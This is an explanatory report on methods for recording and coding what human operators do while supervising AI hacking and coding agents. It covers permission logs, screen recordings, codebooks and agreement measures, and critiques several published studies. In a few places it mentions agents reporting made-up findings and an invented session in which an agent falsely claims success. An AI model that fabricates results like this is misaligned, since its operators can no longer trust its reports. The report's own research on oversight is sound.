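# Logging and coding operator interventions in human-directed hacking agent sessions

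## What operators do in a hacking agent session and what the logs record

A hacking agent is an AI model that runs commands and other software tools in a loop to pursue a security goal, such as finding a weakness in a computer system or gaining access to it. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, use these agents, as do criminals and contestants in hacking competitions. The person who directs or supervises the agent is its operator. Operators choose targets, approve risky steps, change the agent's direction, correct its false claims and sometimes type commands themselves.

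Researchers study hacking agent sessions to find out how much of a result came from the operator and how much from the agent, which helps show how much skill an attacker still needs. A session is one continuous run of an agent with its operator, from the first instruction to the end. A trace is the stored record of a session, including its messages, commands, outputs and times.

### The agent's loop and the operator's view

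The operator types an instruction, and the harness, a program around the model, passes it to the model. The model responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, sometimes after asking the operator for permission, and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. One instruction can lead to dozens of actions. A turn is either one message from the operator or one response from the agent, including all the actions in that response.

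Agents built for hacking use the same loop with more parts. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing system. In the newer one, a supervisor model selects a single task and an executor model carries it out. An ordinary program then checks the result and accepts an observation only if the text matches a stretch of real command output. This check helps later readers of the trace, because model reports sometimes include made-up findings.

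The operator sees scrolling text with the agent's explanations, its commands and their output, and occasional requests for permission. In Claude Code, the operator can press a key to stop the agent immediately or type a message while it works. If tools are running, the message waits in a queue until they finish, so the operator may type a message before it can affect what the agent does.

### Why a record of success is not enough

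In a capture the flag (CTF) contest, solving a challenge reveals a secret string that proves success. Two operators might both submit the string after an hour, even though one typed a single sentence and did nothing more, while the other chose every target and twice steered the agent away from a mistake. If a study records only success, both operators get the same score.

A count of the commands a person typed does not show how much judgement they exercised. In the older generation of PentestGPT, a person runs every command that the model proposes and returns the output. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) credits the people in that arrangement with "tool execution and judgment". In the study by Lovelace and colleagues, the operator also entered every command but could not select actions, correct the model or change the plan. A log of typed commands would look much the same in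 both cases. Lovelace and colleagues' operator still described the screen to the model when a step needed a graphical interface, and could end a command early if its output showed a sustained pattern of failure.

An operator's success at a task also doesn't always reflect how well they understand the solution. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) reports on ten experienced developers who used a coding agent on unfamiliar software. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few but explained it well.

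Randomised trials have a similar gap, because their results do not show what participants did with the AI. These trials give AI to only some participants and compare results to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reviews existing reporting frameworks and finds that they give no guidance on documenting users' instructions, the degree of autonomy, or how people modified or accepted outputs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that observations of how volunteers use an AI system should rank equally with the quantitative results. Those observations are the main data for studying the operator's contribution.

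### Five kinds of operator act

An intervention is any act by the operator after the opening instruction that could change what the agent does or what the session achieves. Approvals, redirections, corrections and manual commands are interventions. The log should also record reading and waiting, which take up much of an operator's time but change nothing by themselves.

An approval is permission for an action that the agent has proposed. For example, an agent in a lab asks to open a test web page and the operator chooses "yes". Operators also give permission in advance with a rule (pre-approval), such as one that lets the agent list files without asking. When the agent does ask, the operator can also refuse, so it makes sense to log both answers as permission decisions.

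A redirection changes the agent's target, method or limits, as in "Leave the practice web server and look at the file server." A correction rejects or repairs a false claim. For example, the agent reports that it has found the secret string, and the operator points out that the string is sample text from a help page. One message can both redirect and correct, which makes interventions harder to count later.

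A manual command is one that the operator types and runs without the agent, such as checking in a second window that the test server is still up. The operator spends the rest of the session reading the agent's output, following its steps live, or waiting for a slow command to finish.

### Which recording stream holds which act

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recorded ten professionals whom they compared with AI agents on a university network. The professionals' machines saved screen video, keyboard and mouse activity, terminal input and output, the active window and network events. Participants could also type a short command to save a timestamped note. The team then synchronised all the streams. Few traces of operators and agents are likely to be this complete, and even here each stream misses some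 activity.

| Act | Agent log | Permission log | Terminal history | Screen recording | Operator's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | Whether the action ran | The decision and its source | Nothing | The prompt and the answer | The reason, if written down |
| Redirection | Full text | Nothing | Nothing | The message as typed | The reason, if written down |
| Correction | Full text | Nothing | Nothing | The message as typed | How the operator knew |
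| Manual command | Usually nothing | Nothing | Command and output | The window in use | The purpose |
| Reading or waiting | A gap between times | The wait at a prompt | A gap between times | What was on screen | Occasional remarks |

The agent log is the file where the agent's software stores the conversation. Claude Code, for example, records each message, tool use and result. The agent log is the best source for redirections and corrections because it contains the operator's words, but a researcher has to check who wrote each message. Kramer (2026) reports that the parser in *Blacklight*, a toolkit for analysing the files that coding agents leave on a computer, at first labelled agent messages as human, which inflated the count. Claude Code's exported usage data can cause a similar error because it contains a "user prompt" event even for turns that the software starts on its own.

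Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes a permission log that labels each approval decision with its source. The categories separate a one-time "yes", a standing "yes, and don't ask again", a "no", and a prompt that the user dismissed without answering. Another category, "config", covers decisions that the software made without asking. In an interactive terminal session, a standing "yes" appears once as a human choice, and every later action under that rule appears as "config". The log does not record which rule or setting produced a "config" entry, so an operator's earlier choice and a company-wide policy look the same. The one-time "yes" category also includes some grants that last for the rest of the session.

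Refusals are easy to miss because a refused action never runs and leaves no result. Anyone who reads only the results will conclude that the operator agreed to everything. Software updates can also change how many refusals are logged. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged certain failed permission requests as user refusals, but it now logs them as "config". A study that spans the change could find fewer refusals even if operators behaved the same.

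Newer versions also ask the operator for approval less often. Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a classifier, a second automated check, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. A low approval count may therefore reflect the settings more than the operator's trust in the agent.

Terminal history records manual commands only if the operator types them where the recorder is running. For this reason, Lin and colleagues told participants to use only the default terminal and one command shell. If the agent and the operator share a machine, someone must also separate the agent's commands from the operator's.

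Only a screen recording properly shows when an operator is reading. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied an early code-suggestion tool whose usage data held only momentary events, such as the display, acceptance or rejection of a suggestion. The data missed the checking and thinking between those events. The team had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label 3,137 segments, which nearly doubled the estimate of how much time they spent on the tool. One label covered accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it later, so a logged "accept" is weak evidence that the programmer had judged the suggestion good.

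The same difference appears with coding agents. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers at Microsoft, who followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their prompts but stopped it early for only 11%. A log of interruptions would have missed most of that supervision. These studies cover software development, so their percentages may not hold for hacking, but the interface is much the same.

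Notes are the only stream that directly records operators' reasons. Lin and colleagues asked participants to note why they were pursuing a particular target and what their overall approach was. But participants record only what they think to write down, and they write little when they are busy.

### What no stream captures

No log stream records an operator's decision not to intervene. If the agent starts on a doubtful plan and the operator does nothing, the operator may have judged the plan worth a try, missed the problem, or left the room. A screen recording may narrow down the explanation.

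Researchers who are present during a session occasionally observe a decision not to act. One developer in the study by Kumar and colleagues realised from a long test run that the tests were failing. Without stopping the agent or telling it, the developer worked on the problem by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. The researchers knew this because they had asked participants to think aloud. Notes can also record part of such a decision. A participant in the university test wrote that a directory server was "still worth investigating later" but never went back to it. It is unclear from the published account whether this was deliberate or an oversight.

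Another approach is to have an outside annotator judge the points where the operator did not intervene. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), an AI annotator following human-written guidelines reads the agent's proposed action, the history and what happened next, then labels the point "redirect", "hard-pause" or "allow". It chooses "redirect" only when there is concrete evidence that the action may impede the task and that guidance would help. These labels mark where an intervention would probably have been useful, but they cannot establish whether the operator considered one. The annotator has also seen what happened next, which the operator had not.

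It is hard to tell from logs what a person was thinking. *TutorTrace* (2026), a study of people learning to program with AI, found that editor records alone were not enough to reliably distinguish thinking about code from thinking about an error. Asking operators to label a video of their own session helps, but the labels depend on their memory and honesty.

### An invented session

The following session is invented. It takes place in an isolated lab with two practice servers, and the goal is to find a secret string that the lab's owner has hidden. It lasts 60 minutes, and the agent runs 94 commands.

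The operator gives one opening instruction, makes 12 permission decisions (11 granted, 1 refused), sends 3 redirections and 1 correction, and types 6 manual commands. Each granted permission covers a single command, so the other 83 agent commands run under rules the operator set beforehand. The operator spends 24 minutes reading, typing or deciding. Of the session's 8 choices of target or method, the operator makes 5 (one in the opening instruction, three in the redirections and one through a manual command) and the agent makes 3.

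| Minute | Actor | Event type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator | Opening instruction | Agent starts on the practice web server |
| 2 | Agent | Command under a standing rule | Lists the machines in the lab |
| 9 | Operator | Approval | The proposed command runs |
| 17 | Operator | Refusal | A proposed server restart does not happen |
| 23 | Operator | Redirection | Agent moves to the practice file server |
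| 35 | Agent | Claim | Reports that it has found the secret string |
| 37 | Operator | Correction | Agent drops the claim, since the string was sample text |
| 46 | Operator | Manual command | Unpacks an archive that the agent had skipped |
| 50 | Agent | Command under a standing rule | Finds the unpacked files |
| 58 | Agent | Command under a standing rule | Prints the real string, and the lab's checker accepts it |

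The manual command at minute 46 appears only in the terminal history and the screen recording. A researcher who had only the agent log would credit the agent with finding the files.

### From events to codes to a measure

To get a finding from an event table, researchers first remove duplicates and software-generated messages. They then divide the table into coding units, label each unit using a codebook, and calculate a result from the labels. Their choices at each step affect that result.

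The coding unit is the stretch of a trace that receives a label. It can be as short as a turn or as long as a subtask. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a scheme for recorded programming sessions, uses a "block", which is one message from the person and everything the agent does until the next message. The invented session would have five blocks, one for the opening instruction and one for each of the four later messages. The 12 permission decisions and 6 manual commands would fall inside those blocks, so counting blocks would miss most of the operator's actions.

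*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) divides 20,574 sessions into a larger unit, the episode. Each episode includes what the developer wanted, what the agent did wrong, how the developer pushed back and what the consequences were. Minutes 35 to 37 of the invented session would be one episode. Every episode needs a quotation from the conversation, and the instructions prioritize precision over completeness. This helps keep coders from recording problems that didn't happen, but it misses mistakes that an operator fixes with a manual command without mentioning them in the conversation.

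A codebook is the written list of categories and definitions that coders use to label a trace. Kumar and colleagues drafted one of their codebooks from two participants' traces and revised it using traces from two more. Much of the work is deciding how to label messages that fit more than one category, such as "That is sample text, try the file server", which both corrects and redirects the agent. Qiao and colleagues code each prompt on four separate aspects, including what it refers to and how it steers the agent, so one message can carry several codes. Mozannar and colleagues allowed one label per segment, and typing took priority over thinking if both occurred. Both rules are defensible, but they give different totals from the same trace. Once the rules are fixed, a second coder usually labels some of the same material to test whether two people apply the definitions the same way.

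Coders also need a standard of proof for what the agent reports. Lovelace and colleagues credited a subtask only when the transcript contained command output or other direct evidence, and the model's own claim did not count. Under that rule, the claim at minute 35 gets no credit, even before the operator objects to it.

The last step is arithmetic, where the main danger is mixing units. Qiao and colleagues separate states, which last for a time, from events, which happen at a moment. They report states as percentages of time and events as counts, and never combine the two. An approval counts as one event whether it took one second or followed ten minutes of reading. The human share, the measure that draws the most interest, is the part of a session credited to the operator as a fraction of a stated total. That total might be commands, minutes or decisions, and the share in the invented session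 is different for each.

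## The William & Mary and IBM study: coding 2,299 messages from a live contest

Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, applied this whole process to a real contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour CTF on a university campus. IBM also lists the work under the title *From assistance to autonomy*. The abstract there gives a total of 95 contestants, so fewer than half joined the study.

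### An assistant that proposed commands for people to run

The researchers built the assistant, CTFriend, to look like an ordinary chatbot. Participants could choose among three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the assistant could search a library of CTF documents before answering. Each participant logged in with a personal token, so the researchers could link every conversation to one person. They collected 2,299 messages in 168 chat logs from 38 participants.

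Participants ran many of the commands themselves. CTFriend proposed a command or wrote a script, and the participant copied it, ran it on their own machine and often pasted the output back into the chat. Only people could submit a solution. The study therefore examines assisted hacking more than supervision of an autonomous agent, and its results may not apply to operators who watch an agent run dozens of commands by itself.

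This arrangement also limits the record. The researchers had chat logs, surveys and contest scores, but they describe no recording of terminals or screens. When someone didn't report running a command, the researchers therefore could not tell whether that person had run it.

The chat logs have a median length of 9 messages and a maximum of 56. Although the researchers had told them not to, a few novices kept one conversation open for most of the contest and worked on several challenges in it, so a log is not always one attempt at one challenge.

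### From a draft codebook to 9,312 labels

One trained coder labelled all the logs. The first codes were deductive, meaning the team chose them before reading the data. They came from the study's own survey questions about working with AI, a published classification of AI errors, and a published survey of prompting techniques.

The coder then added inductive codes, which come from the data, by reading randomly chosen logs until 50 participant turns in a row had produced no new code. Researchers call this stopping point saturation. The rule works well for common behaviour but can miss rare acts. If an act occurs at random in 1% of turns, there is about a 60% chance that a given run of 50 turns doesn't contain it (0.99^50). The coder had another chance to catch rare acts in the next phase, which refined the subcodes and definitions on 40 randomly chosen logs.

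The team then froze the codebook and began the main coding. Freezing the definitions keeps the first logs comparable with the last. The coder labelled prompts by participant turn, responses by assistant turn, and broader patterns by episode, meaning a single task the participant was working on. One unit could have several codes. The whole process took over 170 hours and produced 9,312 occurrences of 72 codes and subcodes, or a little over a minute of work per label.

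These are the codes that matter most for the operator's contribution:

| Code | What the coder had to see | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate full challenge | The participant gives the assistant the whole challenge and asks it to solve it or plan most of the solution | 210 |
| Delegate major subtask | The participant hands over a task that usually has several logical steps | 86 |
| Delegate minor subtask | The participant hands over a task that usually has one step | 102 |
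| Simple approval | The participant picks or confirms a course of action that the assistant proposed, without adding notable context | 340 |
| Command or code rejection | The participant rejects a proposed command or piece of code before running it | 23 |
| System output | The participant pastes in the output of a command or tool with little or no comment | 407 |
| Success | The assistant completes the task, or the participant does so with its instructions | 212 |
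| Failure | The assistant fails to complete the task | 230 |
| Unknown but resolved | The task has clearly ended, but the outcome is unclear | 221 |

A "simple approval" in this codebook is weaker than an approval in a coding agent's permission log, because the participant is agreeing to a plan in conversation and no software is paused until they approve. The "success" code, like a contest score, doesn't separate the assistant's work from the participant's.

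The short version of the codebook also mistakenly gives the same definition for two separate codes, one for a participant who noticed that a nearly correct answer was close and one for a participant who failed to notice. A second coder would need the longer codebook on the project's website, which includes decision rules and examples.

### One coder, 21 days apart

To test the labels, the coder waited 21 days, then relabelled 50 randomly chosen logs without seeing the earlier labels. The researchers report a positive agreement of 0.74 and a median Jaccard coefficient of 0.79 for the codes they used in their findings.

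Both measures concern how often two rounds of coding apply the same code to the same unit. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain them in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* for medical tests with a yes-or-no result, and the same arithmetic works for a code that is either present or absent. It starts from four counts: *a* is the number of units that got the code both times, *b* the number that got it only the first time, *c* only the second time, and *d* neither time.

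Raw agreement is the share of units on which the two rounds match. It is the simplest measure, but it is misleading for rare codes because nearly all the matches are units where the code is absent. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 turns and each marks 10 as rejections of a command, but they have only 5 of those turns in common. Then *a*, *b* and *c* are all 5, and *d* is 985.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
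|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | 0.99 |
| Positive agreement | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.50 |
| Jaccard coefficient | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | about 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) | about 0.50 |

The two coders agree on 99% of turns, but each labels as rejections only half of the turns that the other does. Raw agreement would still be 98% if they had no rejections in common.

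Positive agreement ignores the turns that neither coder marked. It divides the number of turns both coders marked by the average number each marked, which here gives 5 out of 10. The Jaccard coefficient divides the same number by the number of turns that at least one coder marked, which gives 5 out of 15. Vanbelle and her co-authors note that a Jaccard value of 0.5 or less means that, once one observer has given a positive rating, the other agrees no more often than a coin toss would.

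Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of marking. Each coder in the example marks 1% of turns, so by chance both would mark the same turn 0.01% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 98.01% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9802, and kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, using one pooled rate for both coders and a small correction for sample size. The two measures are almost identical in this example, but they differ more when one coder uses a code much more often than the other.

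Small counts also make all these figures unstable. If the two coders had agreed on one more turn as a rejection, 6 instead of 5, positive agreement would have risen from 0.50 to 0.60. Vanbelle and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure. The contest study reports an interquartile range of 0.17 for its Jaccard values, which shows how much they vary but not how precisely the team measured them.

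When both measures are calculated from a single table of counts, a positive agreement of 0.74 corresponds to a Jaccard coefficient of only 0.59. The reported median Jaccard of 0.79 must therefore summarise several values, probably one for each code. If so, at least half of the codes scored at least 0.79, while others, perhaps frequent ones, lowered the combined figure. The summary doesn't identify the weaker codes. The test can't have shown much about command rejections in any case, because there were only 23 in the whole collection, and a random 50 of the 168 logs would contain about seven.

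The test shows that one person was fairly consistent over time, but not that two people would agree. A coder could apply an unusual definition of "delegation" and still apply it the same way three weeks later. Vanbelle and her co-authors give an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Four of them agree with each other on 85% to 95% of the recordings. The fifth calls far more recordings abnormal and agrees with the others on only 45% to 60%. If that doctor repeated the task after three weeks, the two rounds might match very well without revealing the disagreement with the other four.

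The researchers acknowledge that their test measures consistency, not correctness, and say they used a single expert because the material was so technical. Using one expert is understandable given the hours involved, but comparing that expert's labels with a second expert's labels for the same 50 logs would have been much more informative.

### What participants expected to do and what they did

Before the contest, 80% of participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error, 63% said they would ask it to confirm an idea, and 61% said they would refine a solution with it. Another question was how often they would reject suggestions, which 41% expected to do. In the logs, delegation was the most common pattern, at 38%, while confirmation, joint refinement and rejection of suggestions averaged 16%. Participants typically pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction such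 as "solve this".

The researchers conclude that people intended to collaborate but mostly delegated. The logs support the claim that they mostly delegated, but the size of the gap between intention and behaviour is doubtful because the survey and log percentages measure different things. The survey figures are shares of people. For the log figures, the researchers calculated the fraction of each participant's turns or episodes that showed a behaviour, then took the median across participants. Suppose ten people all say they will ask for confirmation, and each does so in one task out of six. The survey figure is 100% and the log figure is 17%, even though everyone did what they said. It would be fairer to compare the survey with the share of participants who showed each behaviour at least once.

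The study's abstract also reports that teams delegated larger subtasks as the contest went on. The appendix shows that this was true of lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience. Someone who began by asking which command would produce a certain output might later ask only what to try next. Higher-scoring teams instead tended to hand over whole challenges early and break the remaining ones into smaller pieces later. The researchers suggest that these teams were collecting the easy points first.

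The codebook's frequencies are a poor measure of who was in charge, because the human share depends on what is counted. The codes under "AI guiding humans" add up to 1,925 labels and those under "human guiding AI" add up to 212, which gives a human share of about 10%. But 949 of the labels in the first group mark the assistant offering next steps that nobody had asked for, whether or not the participant followed them. Without that one code, the human share rises to about 18%. Participants also guided the assistant in ways that the codebook counts elsewhere, such as supplying specialist knowledge (62 labels) or leading it through a chain of reasoning (89 labels). If the measure were commands run on participants' own machines, the human share would be close to 100%.

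### Whether a short gap means that nobody checked

Most participants said in the first survey that they preferred to fully understand a command before running it, but the researchers conclude, partly from response times, that participants typically ran commands immediately. The median gap between a proposed command or piece of code and the participant's message with the output was 23 seconds. When the participant simply approved next steps the assistant had suggested, the median gap was 14 seconds.

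The 23 seconds include everything the participant did between the two messages, such as reading the answer, copying the command, waiting for it to finish and pasting the output back. That leaves very little time for studying a long script. But an experienced contestant might need only two or three seconds to see what a familiar one-line command does. The reported figures don't separate short commands from long scripts, so the median doesn't show whether participants judged the commands quickly or not at all.

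The measure also leaves out many of the people most likely to have checked, because a gap exists only if the participant came back with output. If someone studied a proposal for five minutes and then abandoned it, the median does not include that time. Long gaps are not good evidence of checking either, because people in a 24-hour contest also eat, sleep and work on other challenges.

The 14-second figure is somewhat stronger evidence because there was no command to run. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a participant could read about 55 words in that time, even without typing a reply. Participants who approved a long answer that quickly probably hadn't read all of it, though they may have read the list of options at the end, which was the part they needed.

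The researchers' second argument is that participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. The study doesn't state the total used to calculate this percentage. The codebook records 339 turns in which the assistant proposed a command and 181 in which it wrote code for the participant to run. The 23 rejections are 4.4% of these 520 labels. That is still low, but the coder could count only rejections that participants mentioned in the chat. Participants pasted output in 407 messages, fewer than the 520 proposals, and some of that output may have come from commands they thought of themselves. The log doesn't show how many of the other proposals they ran without reporting back and how many they silently ignored.

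Better software could record some of this. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for logging joint work by people and AI, gives the example of a company where engineers dismiss an AI reviewer's warnings without leaving a record. CHAP would log each dismissal with a category and a written reason. A reject button next to each command in CTFriend would have captured more rejections, if busy contestants had used it. Coding agents that ask for permission already record refusals, although their approval rates raise other problems.

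A third piece of evidence came from the person who wrote the contest's challenges, who read six of the chat logs and thought participants often acted as an interface between the AI and the computer without appearing to assess the steps. This is more convincing than the timing because it is based on what people wrote. But six logs is a small sample, and the logs don't show checks that people made silently.

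Running a command can also be a sensible way to check it. In a contest, a bad command on a player's own machine usually wastes only a few seconds, and the output quickly shows whether the idea was any good. Running unread commands on a client's live network would be reckless, so the CTF result is weak evidence of how carefully professional testers read commands.

Other studies have recorded judgement more directly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes two trivia tournaments with 23 human players and 16 AI agents. For some questions, the organisers recorded a team's own answer, then the AI's answers with their explanations, then the team's decision, so the data include any change of mind. A CTF study could similarly ask participants for their own next step before showing them the assistant's. That would slow the contest down and might also make participants think harder than usual.

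Another option is to ask participants to think aloud. *EJAI* (2026), which tested an AI system for environmental questions about data centres, has a code for a user who "adopts a claim (AI or otherwise) without checking". A language model applied the codes to 15 think-aloud transcripts, and researchers then reviewed the labels. But talking takes time. Because its participants had to think aloud, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), which covers software developers working with a coding agent, does not analyse how long activities took. Researchers who want both think-aloud and timing data would probably need to collect them in separate sessions.

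### Success rates and repeated delegation

Participants who rated their own AI expertise highly succeeded in 62% of their episodes, compared with 27% for those who rated it low. They also used deliberate prompting strategies more often (66% compared with 23%). AI errors affected 17% of the experts' work and 42% of the novices', and the researchers attribute much of the novices' frustration to poor prompts rather than the model's limits.

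The success rate is successes divided by successes plus failures. For the whole collection it is 48%, with 212 successes and 230 failures. It excludes the 221 episodes with an unknown outcome, a third of all the episodes that ended. The rate would be 32% if all of those had failed and 65% if all had succeeded. The gap between experts and novices is large, but its true size depends on how the unknown episodes divide between the two groups.

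Episodes also vary in difficulty, since decoding one piece of text and solving a whole challenge each count as one task. A participant who splits a challenge into small requests can collect several successes along the way, while someone who pastes in the whole challenge gets a single success or failure. Since higher-scoring teams increasingly split their tasks, some of the experts' advantage could come from how the study counts successes.

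The contest scores give separate evidence because they don't depend on the coder. The platform recorded which player submitted each solution, and the researchers checked the chat logs to confirm that this player had worked on the challenge and that no teammate had completed it. Of the participants with high AI expertise but low CTF expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85% solved one challenge or none. The highest scorers reported both kinds. These groups are small, and people who are good with AI may well have other useful computer skills, so the scores can't show that prompting made the difference. Some solutions credited to one player may have been a team effort.

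The lowest-scoring teams had a habit of handing over the full challenge, then handing it over again when the answer didn't work. Among these teams, 23% of full delegations led to another full delegation of the same challenge. The researchers compare this to playing a slot machine, since participants added no new information and seemed to hope for better luck.

The evidence that this habit was unproductive depends on a figure that the paper defines in two conflicting ways. The main text gives repeated delegation a success rate of 13%, lower than the novices' overall rate of 27%. The appendix defines the same variable as the share of repeated delegations that ended in failure. If the appendix is right, only 13% failed, and the figure doesn't show that the habit was unproductive. The researchers probably meant what the main text says, because their whole discussion depends on it, but the published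 definitions don't confirm this.

Trying again is not always a bad strategy. The researchers gave their own autonomous agents up to three attempts at each challenge. If the novices made a mistake, it was repeating the request in the same conversation, where the model still read its earlier failed answer.

### The same challenges with autonomous agents

The researchers tested four autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, each with the three Claude models that participants had used. The best agent, a company's private security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 and would have come third.

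The study reports that the winning agent ran for roughly four hours and cost $95.32. The cost matches the total for all 17 challenges, but the average times in the detailed results add up to almost 15 hours. The four hours therefore can't include all of the agent's attempts, so there is reason for some caution about the claim that it was much faster than the human teams.

The researchers conclude that people were often the bottleneck because they wrote poor prompts and left out context. That is plausible for the novices, but the agents could also run commands directly, while participants had to copy them by hand. For Claude Code, the researchers tried six versions of the instructions and reported the best. The software around the model also mattered a great deal. With Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of the four agents scored 900 points, so removing the person was not enough to produce a good result.

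Some people also took the assistant further than it could go alone. On one of the hardest challenges, which involved the software of an unfamiliar device, one team added its own technical knowledge to the prompts and solved the entire first part, which none of the autonomous agents did. Another team that contributed little made no more progress than the weaker agents.

These models are now old. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, using models available in April 2026, solved every challenge in a different set in under an hour each with little guidance. The balance between people and agents in the campus contest is probably out of date, but the methods for coding the conversations are still current.

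The study includes one example of a person supervising an autonomous agent. The researchers asked the private agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and stepping in. The agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one of the two, it had earlier used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a graphical display. The person told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later asked it to look more widely through the code. The first and last interventions are redirections, while supplying the file is closest to a manual command.

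Three short interventions seem to have rescued a failed attempt, but the researchers describe no further unaided run to show whether the agent needed them. They also give only a narrative account of this supervised session and did not apply the codebook to it, so the study's thousands of labels all cover people using a chat assistant, not a person directing an agent.

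## The Stanford penetration test and METR's developer trial: recording manual work and time

The campus contest study had no record of participants' terminals or screens, so it could not show what they did outside the chat. Two studies from 2025 recorded much more. One, led by Stanford University, compared security professionals with AI agents. The other measured how AI affected software developers' speed. Their recording methods would also work for people directing hacking agents, though nobody in either study did so.

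### What the Stanford team recorded

Lin and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and later published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had four days of access and agreed to work at least 10 hours on a virtual machine the researchers had set up.

The study's agents tested the same network separately, without direction from the professionals. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The team reports that no agent left the permitted area or did anything unsafe, and it describes no interventions by the researchers watching them. The study therefore provides a method for recording manual work but no data on how operators supervise agents.

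The virtual machine recorded its screen in one-minute clips and logged the active window, command history and network connections every two seconds. The team later merged the terminal and window records into one list of events for automated analysis and kept the video for manual review.

The participants were instructed to record their findings and reasons in timestamped notes, and to log when they started and stopped work and how they achieved any success.

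Much of this work happens outside the terminal, so the video shows activity that would leave little trace in a command history. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a web page that gave them control of Windows machines. The professionals also gave up on an older server that modern browsers refused to load.

Besides requiring one terminal and one shell, the researchers told participants not to change the window manager, create other user accounts or stop the logging services. They assumed these rules did little harm to performance because the required tools are common, but did not test this.

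The recording also began only when a participant received the machine. By then, the participant who finished first had already done significant research on the university's public systems. Any measure of that person's effort is therefore too low, and the unrecorded work probably affected the result.

### What the team did with the recordings

The researchers discuss only one measure of time, active time, which they define as typing within a three-minute window. It varied widely between participants and did not correlate with success. The screen recordings suggest that this is partly because some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, while others explored by hand as their scans ran.

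With only ten people, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers don't report the correlation they found, so a moderate relationship between active time and success remains possible. Typing is also a poor measure of effort in penetration testing. Someone who spends 20 minutes reading scan results would count as inactive for most of that time, even if the reading led to their best finding.

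The team also used the records to describe the usual order of work, from scanning the network to testing weaknesses by hand. It looked most closely at one strong participant, whose commands and notes appear side by side in an appendix. The participant started two scans about five minutes apart. About 20 minutes after the second, they noted that they did not know whether a test of a mail server had worked and that they would need to test the internal servers too. The command history includes the test but not the participant's uncertainty or the resulting plan. The researchers drew on this case when designing the next version of their agent.

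The researchers left most of the material unanalysed. They published no codebook for the notes, no count of notes per participant and no breakdown of time by activity. It would be useful to know, for example, how often participants carried out the intentions they had written down. They say they plan to improve the equipment to capture events more accurately, which suggests the records had some gaps.

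### How METR labelled developers' screens

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, went further in turning video into data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they already knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of the time. The early-2025 AI tools are now far out of date, but the method of labelling the video is still useful.

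The developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR then paid people by the hour to watch 128 of the recordings (143 hours of video) and label what the developer was doing. The labellers had to be good programmers and know the AI tool that most of the developers used. They used 27 detailed categories, and their timing was accurate to about 10 seconds.

These labels are the most relevant to someone directing an agent:

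| Label | What the labeller had to see |
|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | The developer is writing an instruction for the AI |
| Waiting on generation | The developer is waiting for the AI's code or answer |
| Reading generation | The developer is reviewing what the AI suggested |
| Generation taken | The developer accepts the suggestion and doesn't abandon it later |
| Generation rejected | The developer turns the suggestion down, or accepts it and later undoes it |
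| AI code cleaning | The developer tidies up accepted code but keeps most of it |
| Thinking | The developer is present and seems to be considering the next step |
| Unrelated | The developer is doing something else, such as changing the music |
| Paused | The developer seems to have left the computer |

Two of these labels depend on what happens later. Marking a suggestion as taken is more informative than logging an "accept" because it means the developer kept the suggestion, but the labeller has to watch the rest of the recording before deciding.

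"Thinking" and "paused" are harder to separate, because the screen can be still during both. Labellers were instructed to write "unknown" when they were unsure, which is better than forcing a guess. When activities were mixed, a whole stretch counted as writing if the developer was writing code for more than half of it, and reading needed its own label only if it lasted for roughly 30 seconds.

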